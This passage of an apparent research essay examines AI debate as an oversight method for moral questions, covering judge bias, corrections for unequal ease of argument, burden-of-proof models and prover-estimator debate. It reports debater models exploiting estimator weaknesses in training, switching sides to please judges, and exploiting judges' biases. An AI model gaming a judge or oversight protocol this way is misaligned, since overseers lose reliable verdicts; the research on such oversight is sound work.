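| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A because all the original people gain and the added people have lives worth living, if only just. Z seems better than A+ because everyone has equal welfare, and both total and average welfare are higher. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. More generally, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any population of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and imagined the lives in Z as containing nothing but "muzak and potatoes".

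Suppose the same judge hears three debates. In the first, a debater argues that adding people with worthwhile lives while making everyone else happier is an improvement. In the second, a debater argues that making people equal while raising their average welfare is an improvement. Both should win easily. In the third, a debater argues that Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, is better than A, a smaller population of very happy people. This debater will probably lose. The judge would then have accepted both steps and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

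The rules of an AI debate can therefore determine which side has the easier task. In one short exchange about the conclusion, the opponent of Z can describe the muzak and potatoes, but if the rules make the debaters narrow the dispute to a single step in the argument, as in Barnes and colleagues' experiments, the opponent has to attack a step that almost everyone accepts.

Parfit and Huemer disagree about when an argument's conclusion justifies rejecting one of its steps. Parfit says people must judge A+ without considering the rest of the argument, since any of the inconsistent beliefs looks false if one assumes the others. Huemer accepts that it can be rational to reject a premise because of what it implies. People know that things move, for example, even if they can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. But someone who is 90% sure that Z is not better than A must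 doubt Huemer's three premises (the two steps and the principle that lets him combine them) by at least 30% on average.

The known ways of escaping the conclusion are hard to defend too. One is to judge a population by its average welfare, which makes A+ worse than A. But as the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out, this also implies that a world with one person in constant torment would be worse than a world with millions of people in very slightly less torment. Parfit suggested that a change can be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects. He wrote that this view seemed to him, "at times, crazy." The difficulty is that music ranges gradually from Mozart down to muzak, so it is hard to say why no amount of slightly worse music could make up for the loss.

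Huemer proposes five tests for deciding whether to revise an intuition.

- Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions?
- Could a known bias explain it?
- Are there several independent arguments against it?
- Does it lack support from other intuitions or from a satisfactory theory?
- Does the opposite view have a natural theoretical explanation?

Huemer answers yes to all five for the intuition that Z is worse than A. He suspects several biases, including people's tendency to imagine which world they would rather live in and their inability to picture very large numbers. The intuition about Maria does better. It conflicts with the widely accepted view that a hospital may decline to start treatment, and a bias towards patients one can picture could explain it, but other intuitions support it, including that people should keep promises and that patients should be able to trust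 their doctors. Huemer treats none of the tests as decisive.

### What makes a verdict biased

Calling a verdict biased implies that a better verdict was possible. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, a position is sound when the relevant reasons show that it is true, and a verdict is biased when it depends on something unconnected to the truth. This definition of bias is clear, but we can't measure bias directly without already knowing which moral positions are true.

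Other philosophers hold that the right answer is whatever people would accept after ideal reflection on every relevant argument. On this view, a judge's bias is the gap between their verdict and the one they would reach after such reflection. Researchers could measure part of this gap by giving judges more time and more arguments and seeing where their opinions settle. But Rawls conceded that reflection might not lead even one person to a unique answer. If two judges would still disagree about the ventilator after ideal reflection, their opposing verdicts could both be unbiased.

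According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism*, expressivists think that moral statements primarily express emotions or similar attitudes rather than describe facts, though critics ask what emotion somebody expresses by saying that eating meat is *not* wrong. An expressivist can still call a verdict biased to express disapproval of how the judge reached it, for instance by caring more about one named patient than about three unnamed ones. On this view, someone who doesn't share that disapproval has made no factual mistake.

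All three can agree that a verdict is biased when it depends on something the judge considers irrelevant. The encyclopedia's article on reflective equilibrium cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Recognizing this as a fault requires no moral theory, so researchers can correct for speaking order without settling what moral truth is. Correcting for Maria's story is more controversial because people disagree about whether her daughter's presence is a distraction or a reason.

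### Whether shifts in opinion show progress

In the survey research described earlier, opinion tended to move towards positions with an advantage in arguments about harm and fairness. That could be moral progress, or those arguments could simply be more persuasive. Strimling and colleagues' model is compatible with either explanation.

People who approve of results such as greater acceptance of homosexuality grew up during the change, so their approval may be a product of the same persuasion rather than evidence of progress. A utilitarian like Bentham has an independent reason to approve. He thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, so he believes opinion improves when it follows true claims about harm. Someone who thinks that loyalty or purity also matters could regard some of the same changes as losses. The surveys cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which reasons count.

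Ancient history doesn't settle the question either. Bentham emphasised that the Greeks and Romans openly accepted sex between males. Later Europeans punished it with death, so opinion has not always moved towards tolerance. But much of what the Greeks accepted was sex between men and boys, and there are now strong arguments that this is harmful.

A better test would be whether people keep their new opinions after hearing the strongest case against them. If they had changed their minds only because one side's arguments were easier to make, many of them should return to their old opinions after a long exchange with a skilled opponent. If most of them kept their new opinions, anyone who defines soundness by ideal reflection would have some evidence of progress, but a realist would also need a reason to think that reflection leads people towards the truth. The surveys did not test this, because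 they recorded only what people believed and which arguments they recognised.

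## Correcting the verdict for unequal difficulty

If a position can win because it is easy to argue, a judge might try to allow for that. Buckley and Taylor proposed a rule for doing this in tournaments. The judge would first decide which team was most persuasive, then adjust the result if the teams did not have an equal opportunity to succeed. The winner would be the team that "convinced you most given their likelihood of convincing you at all".

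### Scoring a debate like a dive

Buckley and Taylor compare their rule to scoring in diving, which depends on a dive's difficulty rating as well as its execution. A poor attempt at a very hard dive can therefore score about the same as a good attempt at an easy one. They think the case for such a rule is even stronger in debating, because teams can't choose their sides the way divers choose their dives.

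Judges would adjust for a lopsided motion, awkward tactics by other teams and their own convictions. Suppose a judge who strongly favours small government hears a superficial speech for it and a careful speech against it. Under the rule, the judge could still favour small government afterwards and give the win to the team that argued against it. Judges already make some allowances like this, such as being lenient towards a team whose opponents define the motion unexpectedly, because that team has to invent a new case on the spot.

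Buckley and Taylor expect critics to say that the rule abandons persuasion, which is the point of a debate. They reply that someone who wins a race with a 50-metre head start hasn't really won, and that persuasiveness would still count alongside difficulty. Critics might also call the rule subjective. Buckley and Taylor answer that judges' opinions already influence results, and that a panel would adjust for difficulty only if its members agreed that one side had the harder task. But panel members who all share a conviction may not notice its effect on their judgment. Eusebius McKaiser complained that liberal judges demanded more of conservative teams without realising it.

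Another possible objection is that judges would overcorrect so much that nobody could win from the intuitive side. Buckley and Taylor doubt that a judge would go that far against the side they naturally find more convincing. They may be right, but they don't explain how a judge should decide how much to adjust.

### Measuring the head start

A simple model shows what the judge would need to know. Suppose debater *i* defends position A and debater *j* defends position B. The log odds that A wins are

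logit P(A wins) = *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* + θ,

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the debaters' skills and θ is the advantage of position A before this judge in this format. If the debaters are equally skilled and A wins 70% of the time, θ is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If A wins half the time, θ is zero.

Side-swapping makes it possible to estimate θ when the debaters are not equally skilled. Let *L*₁ be the log odds that A wins with the original assignment and *L*₂ the log odds that A wins after the debaters exchange positions. The difference in skill enters the two with opposite signs, so

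θ = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2 and *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / 2.

For example, suppose the position against withdrawing Maria's ventilator wins 90% of debates when the stronger debater defends it, and 60% when the weaker one does. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so θ is 1.30 and the skill gap is 0.90. The position would win 79% of debates between equally skilled debaters. Averaging 90% and 60% would give 75%, which slightly understates its advantage.

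Estimating θ precisely takes many debates. If a position wins about 70% of 24 independent verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for θ runs from roughly 0 to 1.7, which corresponds to win rates from about 50% to 85%. With 100 verdicts, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3. Repeated verdicts from one AI judge narrow the interval only for that judge, since another judge may have different weaknesses.

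The model also assumes that a debater is equally skilled on both sides. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that language models had higher skill ratings when they defended positions they believed. If both debaters believe A, whoever defends A gets this boost, and swapping sides doesn't remove it. The boost becomes part of θ and makes A look easier to argue than it would be for debaters without beliefs about the question.

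### Subtracting the whole advantage

Once θ is known, the obvious correction is to subtract it. But θ has three parts:

θ = *v* + *e* + *r*,

where *v* is the contribution of the position's soundness, *e* that of its ease of advocacy and *r* that of the judge's prior. A judge who subtracts all of θ is left with *sᵢ* − *sⱼ*, which is zero for equally skilled debaters. The corrected verdict is then 50% on every question. It is 50% on whether the hospital may take Maria's ventilator, and also on whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go.

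The debater who has to defend the bribe has a harder task, but mostly because taking the bribe would be wrong. Buckley and Taylor accept that some ideas "are simply good or bad", and count this as unfair to the team that gets the bad one. That makes sense in a tournament, which is meant to find the best team, just as difficulty ratings in diving help to rank divers. But in AI debate, the two debaters may be copies of the same model, and the person who asked the question wants to know which answer is right.

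Carro and colleagues used this kind of correction to rate debaters' skill, fitting a model similar to the Elo system in chess to side-swapped debates. OpenAI's o3 scored +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +12.9, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below zero. The researchers used these ratings to determine which models were more persuasive, but the ratings contain no information about any of the 145 questions the models debated.

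Full subtraction would also defeat the purpose of training by debate. A model would earn the same average reward for defending a right answer as for defending a wrong one, so training would not favor the right one.

A judge could instead subtract only *r*, which researchers can estimate by asking for a verdict before the debate. Suppose the judge leans 60 to 40 against withdrawal beforehand, a log odds of 0.41. If θ is 0.85, then 0.44 remains for *v* and *e* together. The position may be no easier to argue than its opponent, in which case its soundness accounts for all 0.44. Or *e* may be 0.84 and *v* −0.40, in which case the position wins most of its debates even though the better reasons are against it. Holding more debates would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how much of it is *v* and how much is *e*. Subtracting *r* may also discard a sound belief that the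 judge already held for reasons neither debater mentions.

### Updating on a persuasive case

Bayes' theorem offers an alternative to subtraction. The judge treats a persuasive case as evidence, and considers how much more often a debater would produce one if the position were right than if it were wrong:

odds after = odds before × P(persuasive case | right) / P(persuasive case | wrong).

Suppose a debater for an easily argued position produces a persuasive case 80% of the time when the position is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Hearing such a case multiplies the odds that the position is right by 80/60, which moves a judge who started at 50% to 57%. For a position that is hard to argue, the figures might be 30% and 5%. A persuasive case then multiplies the odds by six and moves the judge from 50% to 86%.

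A persuasive case for the easy position is weak evidence because the case would probably have been persuasive even if the position were wrong. Ease does no damage if it disappears when the position is wrong. If the easy position had an 80% chance of producing a persuasive case when right and a 10% chance when wrong, such a case would move the judge from 50% to 89%. With the original figures, failing to make a persuasive case lowers the judge's confidence in the easy position from 50% to 33%, but in the hard position only to 42%.

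In a debate, the judge hears both sides. Suppose that exactly one position is right, that each is equally likely to be right before the debate, and that, given which one is right, the quality of one side's case doesn't depend on the quality of the other's. There are then four possible outcomes.

| Cases the judge finds persuasive | Frequency if the easy position is right | Frequency if the hard position is right | Probability that the hard position is right |
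|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 18% | 82% |
| Only the easy position's | 76% | 42% | 36% |
| Only the hard position's | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Neither | 19% | 28% | 60% |

Unlike full subtraction, this method still lets the easy position win. The judge should favour it if only its case is persuasive, which happens in 59% of these debates. But if both cases are persuasive, the judge should favour the hard position, although most people would probably call the debate a draw or follow their intuition. A judge who followed the table would be right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a judge who sided with the easy position unless only the hard one had a persuasive case.

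The improvement depends on the rates being correct, especially the 5%. If debaters could make a persuasive case for a wrong hard position 15% of the time, hearing one would raise the judge's confidence in the position only to 67%, and at 25%, only to 55%. Training could also change the rates. If a judge gives extra credit for a persuasive case on the unpopular side, training a model against that judge will reward it for finding such cases, whether or not the position is right. The 5% would then rise, and the judge would trust these cases too much until somebody measured the rate again.

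Nobody knows these rates for moral questions. To estimate them, a researcher would need a collection of moral positions whose correctness was already established and a record of every attempt to defend them, including the failures. The researcher could limit the collection to positions that almost everyone accepts, such as that judges should refuse bribes, but nearly all of those are easy to defend. The collection would then contain hardly any positions that are both right and hard to defend, which matter most for the correction.

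Bentham's defence of sex between men is one historical example of such a position, but a sample that left out forgotten failures would make persuasive cases for positions that are hard to argue for look more reliable than they are. The intuitions of the people classifying positions as right or wrong would also influence their classifications, so the estimated rates could reproduce the bias they were supposed to correct.

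### Estimating ease from outside the debate

A researcher could instead try to estimate *e* separately and subtract only that. One way is to hold debates on factual questions that resemble the moral one, for example questions whose intuitive answer has a short defence and whose counterintuitive answer has a long one. Suppose that true answers win 80% of these debates when they are intuitive and 60% when they are not. If truth contributes *t* to the log odds, and being intuitive contributes *h*, then

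*t* + *h* = 1.39 and *t* − *h* = 0.41.

So *t* is 0.90 and *h* is 0.49. Here *h* includes both ease of argument and the judges' prior belief in the intuitive answer. If the same value applied to the ventilator question, subtracting it from 0.85 would leave 0.36, and the position against withdrawal would win 59% of debates instead of 70%.

This calculation is possible only because the factual questions have an answer key, and its accuracy depends on how closely those questions match the moral ones. A debater defending a surprising truth about supersonic airliners can quote a document that settles the matter, but no document settles whether arriving first gives Maria a claim to her ventilator. A counterintuitive position may therefore be at a greater disadvantage in ethics than on factual questions. People may also hold their moral intuitions more firmly than their beliefs about aviation policy.

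Another approach is to predict ease from features of the arguments, such as their length, their number of premises and whether they include a named victim. The results of ordinary moral debates can't isolate the effect of each feature. Positions with a named victim might win more often because stories are moving, or because they more often object to a real harm. Randomly rewriting speeches, as Liu and colleagues did for detective stories, avoids this problem. In their experiment, a rhetorical device added 8.6 percentage points, or about 0.35 in log odds when a debate is otherwise even. But this design can measure only features that an experimenter can change without changing the reasons.

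Debaters' own forecasts are easier to collect. Tabbycat uses teams' vetoes as forecasts, but a team that dreads defending bribery is forecasting θ, not *e*. A debater's request to argue against the position it believes would be a more useful sign. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models often switched sides like this to suit the judge described to them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they had an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often.

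Carro and colleagues could not explain the few cases in which models switched sides without a description of the judge. A model that believes withdrawal is right and still asks to argue against it may expect Maria's side to be easier to defend. The rarity of such switches could mean that the side a model disbelieves is seldom much easier to defend, or that models are bad at noticing when it is. The second explanation is plausible, given how badly models overestimated their chances in Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

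Researchers could also measure how the verdict changes with debate length. If the position against withdrawal wins 70% of debates at 100 words a side and 55% at 2,000 words, its advantage in log-odds falls from 0.85 to 0.20, and a reasonable guess is that the short format accounted for the 0.65 difference. But the remaining 0.20 may include an advantage that extra length doesn't remove, such as the judge's sympathy for Maria. Longer debates also give debaters more room to hide flaws, so some of the change may not be an improvement.

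None of these methods is precise enough to rely on alone. Suppose the judges started out evenly split, θ is 0.85, and estimates of *e* range from 0.3 to 1.2. The corrected win rate for the position against withdrawal could then be anything from 63% to 41%. People would have reason not to rely on the original 70%, but because the range includes 50%, they still couldn't tell which side should have won.

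### Holding silence against a debater

Court judges have a related problem, because one side often has better access to the evidence. Economists have studied how a judge should allow for this, usually assuming that the parties can hide evidence but cannot fabricate it. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) explain that hiding evidence is pointless if everyone knows that both sides have all of it and can submit it cheaply, because each piece helps one side, and that side will want to submit it.

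How well this works can depend on the judge. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a well-informed judge who understands the parties' motives may not need them to compete. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed judge, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

When a party may have no evidence, the judge can't tell whether its silence means ignorance or concealment. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) analyses how an arbitrator's decision should change with the quality of each side's information. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as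 they are, because placing the burden of proof on the appropriate side lets the arbitrator learn something even from an apparently inconclusive contest.

A formula in Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, shows how much the judge can infer from silence. Let π be the judge's prior probability that a side is right, *p* the probability that this side has evidence, *F* the probability that any evidence it has is bad enough to hide, and *m* the average probability that the hidden evidence would justify. After hearing nothing from that side, the judge should believe it is right with probability

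[(1 − *p*)π + *pFm*] / (1 − *p* + *pF*).

Suppose the debater for withdrawal may have seen the hospital's record of how accurate its past survival predictions were. A good record would raise the probability that withdrawal is right from 50% to 80%, a bad one would lower it to 20%, and the two are equally likely. If the judge is 90% sure that the debater has seen the record, the debater's silence about it should lower the probability to 25%. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the debater has seen it, silence should lower the probability only to 47%.

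In *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, Che and Severinov (2017) study two parties who may each have seen the same piece of evidence. If neither produces it, the judge should lean against the party that was more likely to have seen it alone. This shifts the burden of proof to that party, which then discloses more. The probability that both have seen the evidence makes no difference, because if both had, one of them would have disclosed it.

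This limits how well a burden of proof can correct for unequal ease of argument. If two copies of one model have the same documents and know the same arguments, neither is better informed, so the judge has no reason to be more suspicious of either. But one position can still be much easier to argue for than the other. A burden of proof is better suited to cases where one debater has private evidence, such as the hospital's records, than to cases where both know every argument and one side's arguments take longer to explain.

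Che and Severinov also describe how the standard of proof, meaning how sure a judge must be before ruling for a side, can reflect how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly taking Maria's ventilator is three times as bad as wrongly leaving it with her, the judge should approve withdrawal only when at least 75% sure that it is right. This changes the decision without distorting the judge's estimate of who is right, but how much worse one mistake is than the other is itself a moral judgment that the debaters may dispute.

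### Arguments that a debater skips

A judge can also learn from which argument a debater chooses. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model with five equal considerations, suppose the first speaker cites consideration 1 and the opponent answers with consideration 3. The score is one each. But under the best rule they found, only consideration 2 defeats consideration 1, so the opponent would have cited it if it supported their side. The judge should therefore be 75% confident in the first speaker's side. If the opponent answers with consideration 2 instead, the judge should be only 20% confident.

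People seem to make similar inferences without a formal rule. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Evidence from Manila is no more informative about the world's capitals than evidence from Cairo, but a debater who skips the city nearest Bangkok may seem to be admitting that it would hurt their case.

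In a moral debate, drawing conclusions from what a debater leaves out could help either side. Judges know the standard arguments for an intuitive position, so they may notice when its advocate omits one. They are less likely to notice a gap in an unfamiliar argument. But they also know the standard objection to withdrawing a ventilator, that it amounts to killing the patient. If the debater for withdrawal doesn't answer it, the judge may infer that there is no answer, even if the debater only lacked room to give one. To draw the right conclusion, the judge needs to know how much room an answer would have taken.

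Kartik and colleagues show that when evidence is burdensome to submit, adding a second party can leave the judge knowing less than one party alone would. Suppose a party has mildly favourable evidence. If it stays silent, the judge will think less of its case than the evidence warrants. But the party expects an opponent's evidence to move the judge, on average, closer to what it believes is the truth, so it has less reason to submit its own. Each party may therefore disclose less because the other is there. They present this as a qualification to arguments like Shin's for adversarial procedures. In an AI debate with a strict word limit, the burden is the number of words an argument takes up, and it is greater for the side whose arguments are long.

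In the model by Kartik and colleagues, a penalty for hiding evidence has the opposite effect, and each party discloses more because the other is there. As an example of such a penalty, they cite the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of deaths and injuries. A judge could penalise an AI debater for concealing a document that was later found, but it would be much harder to prove that a debater had thought of a moral argument and withheld it.

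### Whether judges can apply these rules

The debaters must also know how the judge will interpret silence. Demougin and Fluet illustrate this with a patient who sues a doctor and has only limited evidence of negligence. If the court presumes negligence unless the doctor responds, a careful doctor will produce the records, so silence suggests negligence. If the court presumes nothing, even a careful doctor has no reason to go to the expense of producing them, so silence is weak evidence of negligence. Either practice is justified once everyone expects it. Demougin and Fluet conclude that a rule about the burden of proof can help steer courts and parties towards the better practice. A judge who decides only after an AI debate to hold a debater's silence against it may be drawing an unwarranted inference.

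Experiments suggest that people don't naturally reason as these models require. Block and Parker's *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (2000) tested Shin's theory in disputes where the decisive facts never came out. The decision makers did not make the inferences Shin proposed. Those who heard opposing parties were more inclined to divide the money equally than those who investigated for themselves. An equal division is close to the uninformative 50% that results from subtracting a position's whole advantage.

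In laboratory experiments with one sender and one receiver, Jin et al. (2015) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders left out unless they got repeated feedback. Debate judges could get that feedback by practising on factual questions, where someone can reveal the hidden evidence afterwards. They would then have to apply the same degree of suspicion to moral questions, where nobody can tell them whether it is too much or too little.

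## Changing the exchange to reduce the inequality

Because a judge would struggle to correct a verdict afterwards, researchers have also looked for ways to change the debate so that the difficulty of arguing a position affects the verdict less.

### More rounds and simultaneous turns

More rounds and more time mainly help positions whose arguments take long to explain or find. They don't make it easier to picture the people affected by a decision, such as the three patients waiting for Maria's ventilator.

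Adding one or two turns to a debate may achieve little. Carro and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer hard reading questions. Debates did help in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters could quote from the text.

In the detective stories of Liu and colleagues, each side set the scene, made its argument and then rebutted the other side. Judges had to spend a minimum time on each turn and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. Verdicts still moved towards the side that used a rhetorical device, such as jargon or a fallacy. This is limited evidence against rebuttals, because the researchers didn't change the other side's speeches to answer the device. A debater who could point out a false dilemma might have undone some of its effect.

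Liu and colleagues also mention remedies for the judge, such as checklists and explicit criteria. In the ventilator case, the judge could use a checklist to identify each side's unstated assumptions. The judge would then see that Maria's case has debatable premises too.

Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's extra chance to reply, but they also prevent either side from answering what the other writes in the last round. The judge still reads one speech before the other, so Carro and colleagues prepared each of their 2026 debates in both orders. Speaking order is a small part of the problem, since the 2025 debates on moral questions were about as lopsided with simultaneous turns as without them.

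### Rewording the question and choosing positions

The wording of a question can give one side more to prove. "May a hospital take a ventilator from a patient who needs it?" describes withdrawal as taking and treats keeping the patient on the ventilator as the default. "Which patients should use a hospital's ventilators during a shortage?" does neither. But rewording can change what the debate is about. Replacing "never" with "rarely" in the Australs motion on prosecution would have helped the affirmative teams by giving them a different claim to defend.

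A safer method is to hold the debate under several wordings of the question that should have the same answer. If the side against withdrawal wins 75% of debates under one wording and 55% under another, the wording accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference. The comparison doesn't show whether either wording is neutral.

Debaters who choose their own positions can avoid claims that nobody could defend well. A debater for withdrawal might argue only for withdrawing ventilators from patients who learned about the review schedule when they were admitted. This narrower position is easier to defend and may be better. However, debaters trying to win have a reason to choose whatever position the judge will like. If both choose the intuitive position, nobody argues for the one that is harder to defend.

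Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might need to gather information from the judge before committing to an answer. This makes sense if a hospital wants advice that fits its own values. The debaters would also learn which of the judge's intuitions to appeal to.

### Judging an argument in pieces

Belief bias depends on the judge knowing the argument's conclusion. A debate can reduce this bias by splitting the argument into steps and giving each to a different judge, without revealing the conclusion. For example, a judge deciding only whether arriving first gives a person a claim to a scarce resource may never think of a patient on a ventilator.

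Splitting an argument into steps that are judged separately can remove context that matters, though. Arriving first might create a claim to a seat on a train but not to a ventilator, so a judge who sees only the general principle may accept or reject too much. Longer arguments are also still at a disadvantage, because an argument fails if any judge rejects a step. And splitting prevents judges from replying, as G. E. Moore did, that the conclusion is so clearly wrong that one of the premises must be false. If the judges accepted every step towards Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, a procedure that follows their separate verdicts would have to accept the conclusion too.

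In earlier debates of this kind, the opponent chose which step to challenge and so had to know where the flaw was. Prover-estimator debate removes that requirement.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol for arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

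1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
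4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply about the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, the judge answers directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

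Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose Alice argues that the hospital may withdraw the ventilator, Bob gives this a probability of 30%, and Alice says that is too low. If Bob's probabilities for her subclaims imply 60%, she gains in proportion to the difference of 30 percentage points. Bob can avoid this loss by giving subclaim probabilities that imply 30%. But if Alice is right, he must then have underestimated at least one subclaim, and she can pursue that one until the judge rules on it. The stakes rise at each level, so if Alice is honest and exposes Bob's error at the end, she gains more than she lost along the way.

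Now suppose Alice's case is wrong because exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the case fails, because one of them must be false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, on which Bob's probability is only 10 percentage points too low. If she breaks that one up in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. She earns very little because she can't find a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong.

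Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a minimum average reward, and that Bob can keep her reward below that minimum if she often answers wrongly. Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice if each step has few subclaims. Training that reaches the intended equilibrium therefore produces correct answers to nearly all questions, though not necessarily to any particular one. To approach that equilibrium, developers should update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her.

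The guarantee holds only if Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim, the judge is right at the last level, and Alice's argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition.) Li and colleagues use the same ρ, which is 12 for a chain of 12 necessary steps and 4 for a two-thirds majority. A 5% error rate per subclaim could therefore overturn the chain's conclusion up to 60% of the time and the majority's up to 20%.

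The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With two levels, this is about 16 debates for the two-thirds majority and 144 for the chain. Two levels of 12 steps contain 144 final claims, so for the chain the protocol saves no work over checking every claim.

If all of Alice's arguments are less stable than the protocol requires, she loses even when her conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Rejection is less clearly the safe outcome in the ventilator debate, because Maria would keep the machine and the three waiting patients might die.

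The successor protocol by Li and colleagues, in which Bob checks subclaims at random, has a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for each question separately. But the protocol works for the same class of problems, which still leaves long chains at a disadvantage.

### Whether a moral argument can meet the conditions

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the original version in plain language. Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments, commented that its definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She suggested that honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

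Instead of relying on one chain of argument, the debater for withdrawal could argue separately that withdrawal saves more lives, that patients would choose such a rule before knowing who would fall ill, and that hospitals already decline treatment on the same grounds. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a claim with enough independent support has a stable argument. The construction uses majority voting, so a few mistakes don't change the result.

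However, moral reasons rarely come with a rule for combining them. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on how the subclaims settle the main claim. People might agree to follow the majority of published studies on a drug, but few would put two reasons about survival ahead of one about killing just because two is more than one.

The three reasons for withdrawal also overlap, since they all depend partly on how much the number of survivors matters. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* discusses this weakness and quotes the original paper's admission that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", meaning by asking the judge. The paper formalises a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed as open, and no one who works on debate had checked its analysis.

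Alice also may not be able to know whether moral subclaims are true. A model may say every time that arriving first gives nobody a claim and still not know whether that is right. And Bob's task is to give numbers, so nobody has to present the case for the other side. A judge might hear about Maria but not about the patients waiting for her machine. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing back counterarguments among the open problems for the protocol.

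The conditions are easiest to meet when a moral disagreement depends mostly on facts, such as how accurately doctors can predict survival. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggested fine-tuning a language model through a debate that satisfied the theory. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt, using factual questions about long passages and a stronger model in place of the human judge. Even on these questions the training went badly, because the debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies.

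Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, and argue that the models' size was not the only cause. But both debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result is a warning about this implementation and weaker evidence about how capable models would behave.

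### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Alice, the debater who writes the subclaims and picks which to pursue, could exploit that bias. Irving replied that systematic bias could make even examining every branch unsafe, but that some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of bias.

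Researchers at AISI proposed one such protocol in 2025. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also replace the judge's answers to at most a small fraction ε of questions with any answers he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. Bob can't list in advance every answer he would change, so a saved copy of him decides case by case, and random checks ensure that the copy doesn't intervene too often.

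Suppose an argument depends on ten of the judge's answers, and Bob may overwrite one of them.

| Structure of Alice's argument | Before Bob's change | After Bob's change | Does Alice's argument survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which all ten steps must hold | The judge accepts 10 | 9 remain | No |
| Two separate five-step chains, either of which is enough | Both hold | One holds | Yes |
| Ten considerations, at least six of which must hold | The judge accepts 8 | 7 remain | Yes |
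| Ten considerations, at least six of which must hold | The judge accepts 6 | 5 remain | No |

The rule stops Alice from winning because of a single mistake by the judge. If her argument for Maria depends on the judge wrongly accepting that using a machine gives a patient a claim to it, Bob can overwrite that answer. The rule helps less when an intuition distorts most of the judge's answers, because Bob can change only a few.

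The ten-step chain loses even if the judge was right about every step, because overwriting one of its ten answers changes 10% of them, which is within the limit. A two-step argument is safe at the same error rate, because overwriting one of its answers would change 50% of them. The rule can therefore add to the advantage of a short argument.

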